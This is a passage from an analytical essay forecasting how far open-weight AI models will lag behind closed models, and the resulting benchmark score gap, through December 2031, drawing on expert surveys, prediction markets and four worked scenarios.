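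The frontier shows no sign yet of slowing down. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score of 166 in September 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, kept the frontier on its pace of about 15 points a year.

### Surveys and prediction markets

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, an expert panel of 339 people from industry, universities and policy organisations who make dated forecasts about AI. One question is about the average scores of the best closed and best open-weight models on tests of mathematics, software engineering and abstract puzzles. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the forecast dates as 2025, 2027 and 2030.

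This will be a clear check on the score gap, though perhaps a poor one by 2030. OpenAI has stopped using the software test, SWE-bench Verified, because many of its problems are flawed. If both kinds of model come close to full marks on the other tests, the measured gap will shrink for the same reason it did on the science questions.

Experts have also tended to underestimate how fast scores rise. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, though a reader pointed out that this meant solving only 5 of 15 problems. Forecasters who underestimate how fast the best scores rise will also underestimate the score gap that a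 given lag produces.

It is hard to tell in advance whose forecasts to trust. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later.

Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website to forecast how far open models would lag behind closed ones in 2027 and 2030, giving ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. Their ranges were wide, and their reasons conflicted. One reader thought open models would catch up because progress at closed developers was slowing. Another pointed to the growing cost of training, including "increasingly rarefied training data". Carlini considers this one of the hardest of his 30 questions to predict.

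Manifold has markets based on Carlini's question. In *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, traders expected a lag of 9.3 months in 2027, and in the version for 2030 they expected 14 months. Both markets measure the lag on the day an open model comes out. By Raschka's count, that lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. For 2030, traders gave a 29% chance of no lag, a 56% chance of more than a year, and a 15% chance of something in between.

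These numbers deserve little weight because the 2027 market had two traders and the 2030 market had four. The question's wording may also have led traders towards long lags, because it describes a steady delay of two years and gives GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B as an example, though those models came out 16 months apart.

Manifold's market *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, which runs to 2030, stood at 75% with sixteen traders. One commenter objects that the lag has not exceeded eight months since mid-2023. If that is right, open models cannot "remain" a year behind, and the 75% mainly reflects how traders expect a badly worded question to resolve.

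The most carefully argued short-term forecast comes from FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company. In mid-2026 it gave a 13% chance that an open-weight model would hold first place on a major general index for at least a quarter of the days in 2027. It gave a 35% to 45% chance that an open model would take first place at all. The first probability is much lower because it requires 91 days in first place, and a new leader typically stays there for only about seven weeks. Taking first place would bring the lag to zero, though probably only briefly.

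### Four cases for December 2031

None of these forecasts gives both a lag and a score gap for the end of 2031. The cases below use different speeds and lags, and the score gap in each is the speed multiplied by the lag. They start from a frontier that rises by 15 ECI points a year and Epoch AI's average lag of six months, calculated without ties.

The last column shows the advantage in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods) that each lag implies if effective compute grows 30-fold a year at today's speed and 900-fold a year at twice that speed.

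| Case | Speed (points a year) | Lag | Score gap (points) | Closed advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pattern continues | 15 | 6 months | 7.5 | 5.5 times |
| Both sides speed up | 30 | 6 months | 15 | 30 times |
| Both speed up and open models nearly catch up | 30 | 6 weeks | about 4 | 2.3 times |
| Open models slip by a month a year | 15 | 11 months | about 14 | 23 times |

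**Today's pattern continues.** Closed developers would keep roughly the same relative advantage in computing power. Either private data would have to add little to general ability, or open developers would have to obtain similar data or copy its benefits within months. At least one leading open developer would also need to keep publishing its best models. This case is closest to Dborin's flat line.

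**Both sides speed up.** For this to happen, most frontier developers would have to double their speed, as METR estimated Anthropic had, and sustain it for years. Open developers would need the same help from AI researchers about six months later, and enough chips to use it. Both sides would need far more good training tasks, but neither would need exclusive data. Closed developers would have to keep releasing strong models, because open developers learn from those models.

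If the frontier began improving twice as fast in December 2026 while open models continued to gain 15 points a year, open models would be 33 months behind by December 2031, and the score gap would be over 80 points.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects something between these outcomes if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. In a discussion below the 2025 essay, he guesses that a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of a February 2027 closed model during 2028, a lag of 11 to 22 months. He isn't confident about this, and he isn't sure anyone would publish such a model, given the risks.

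**Both speed up and open models nearly catch up.** An average lag of six weeks would be very hard to achieve because the lag grows between open releases. Even if each new open model exactly matched the frontier, developers would have to release a better one every three months. Closed developers' private data would have to be of little use, or open developers would have to copy its benefits within weeks. Open developers would also need almost as much effective compute as closed ones. That might happen if a large American company published the weights of its best model, or if Chinese developers gained unrestricted access to advanced chips.

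For open models to fall behind by another month each year, the closed advantage in effective compute would have to grow by about a third every year. Data could supply some of that growth but probably not all of it, since having twice as much text as a rival seems to be worth only a month or two. Chip shortages could add about three months to the lag, and effective barriers to distillation could add up to four. The lag could therefore reach 11 months without any advantage from enterprise data, so a longer lag in 2031 would not by itself show that data had caused it.

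Release policy could matter more than all of this. If the leading open developers released no better open models for a year, the lag would grow by 12 months, more than twice the total increase in the last case. At today's rate of progress, the score gap would grow by 15 points.

All four cases also extrapolate the ECI far beyond its past range. The frontier rose by about 40 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Five more years would add 75 points at the current rate, or 150 at twice that rate. Epoch AI would need much harder tests to measure scores that high, and its choice of tests could change the measured gap. Closed models would probably look further ahead on long office tasks than on short programming problems.
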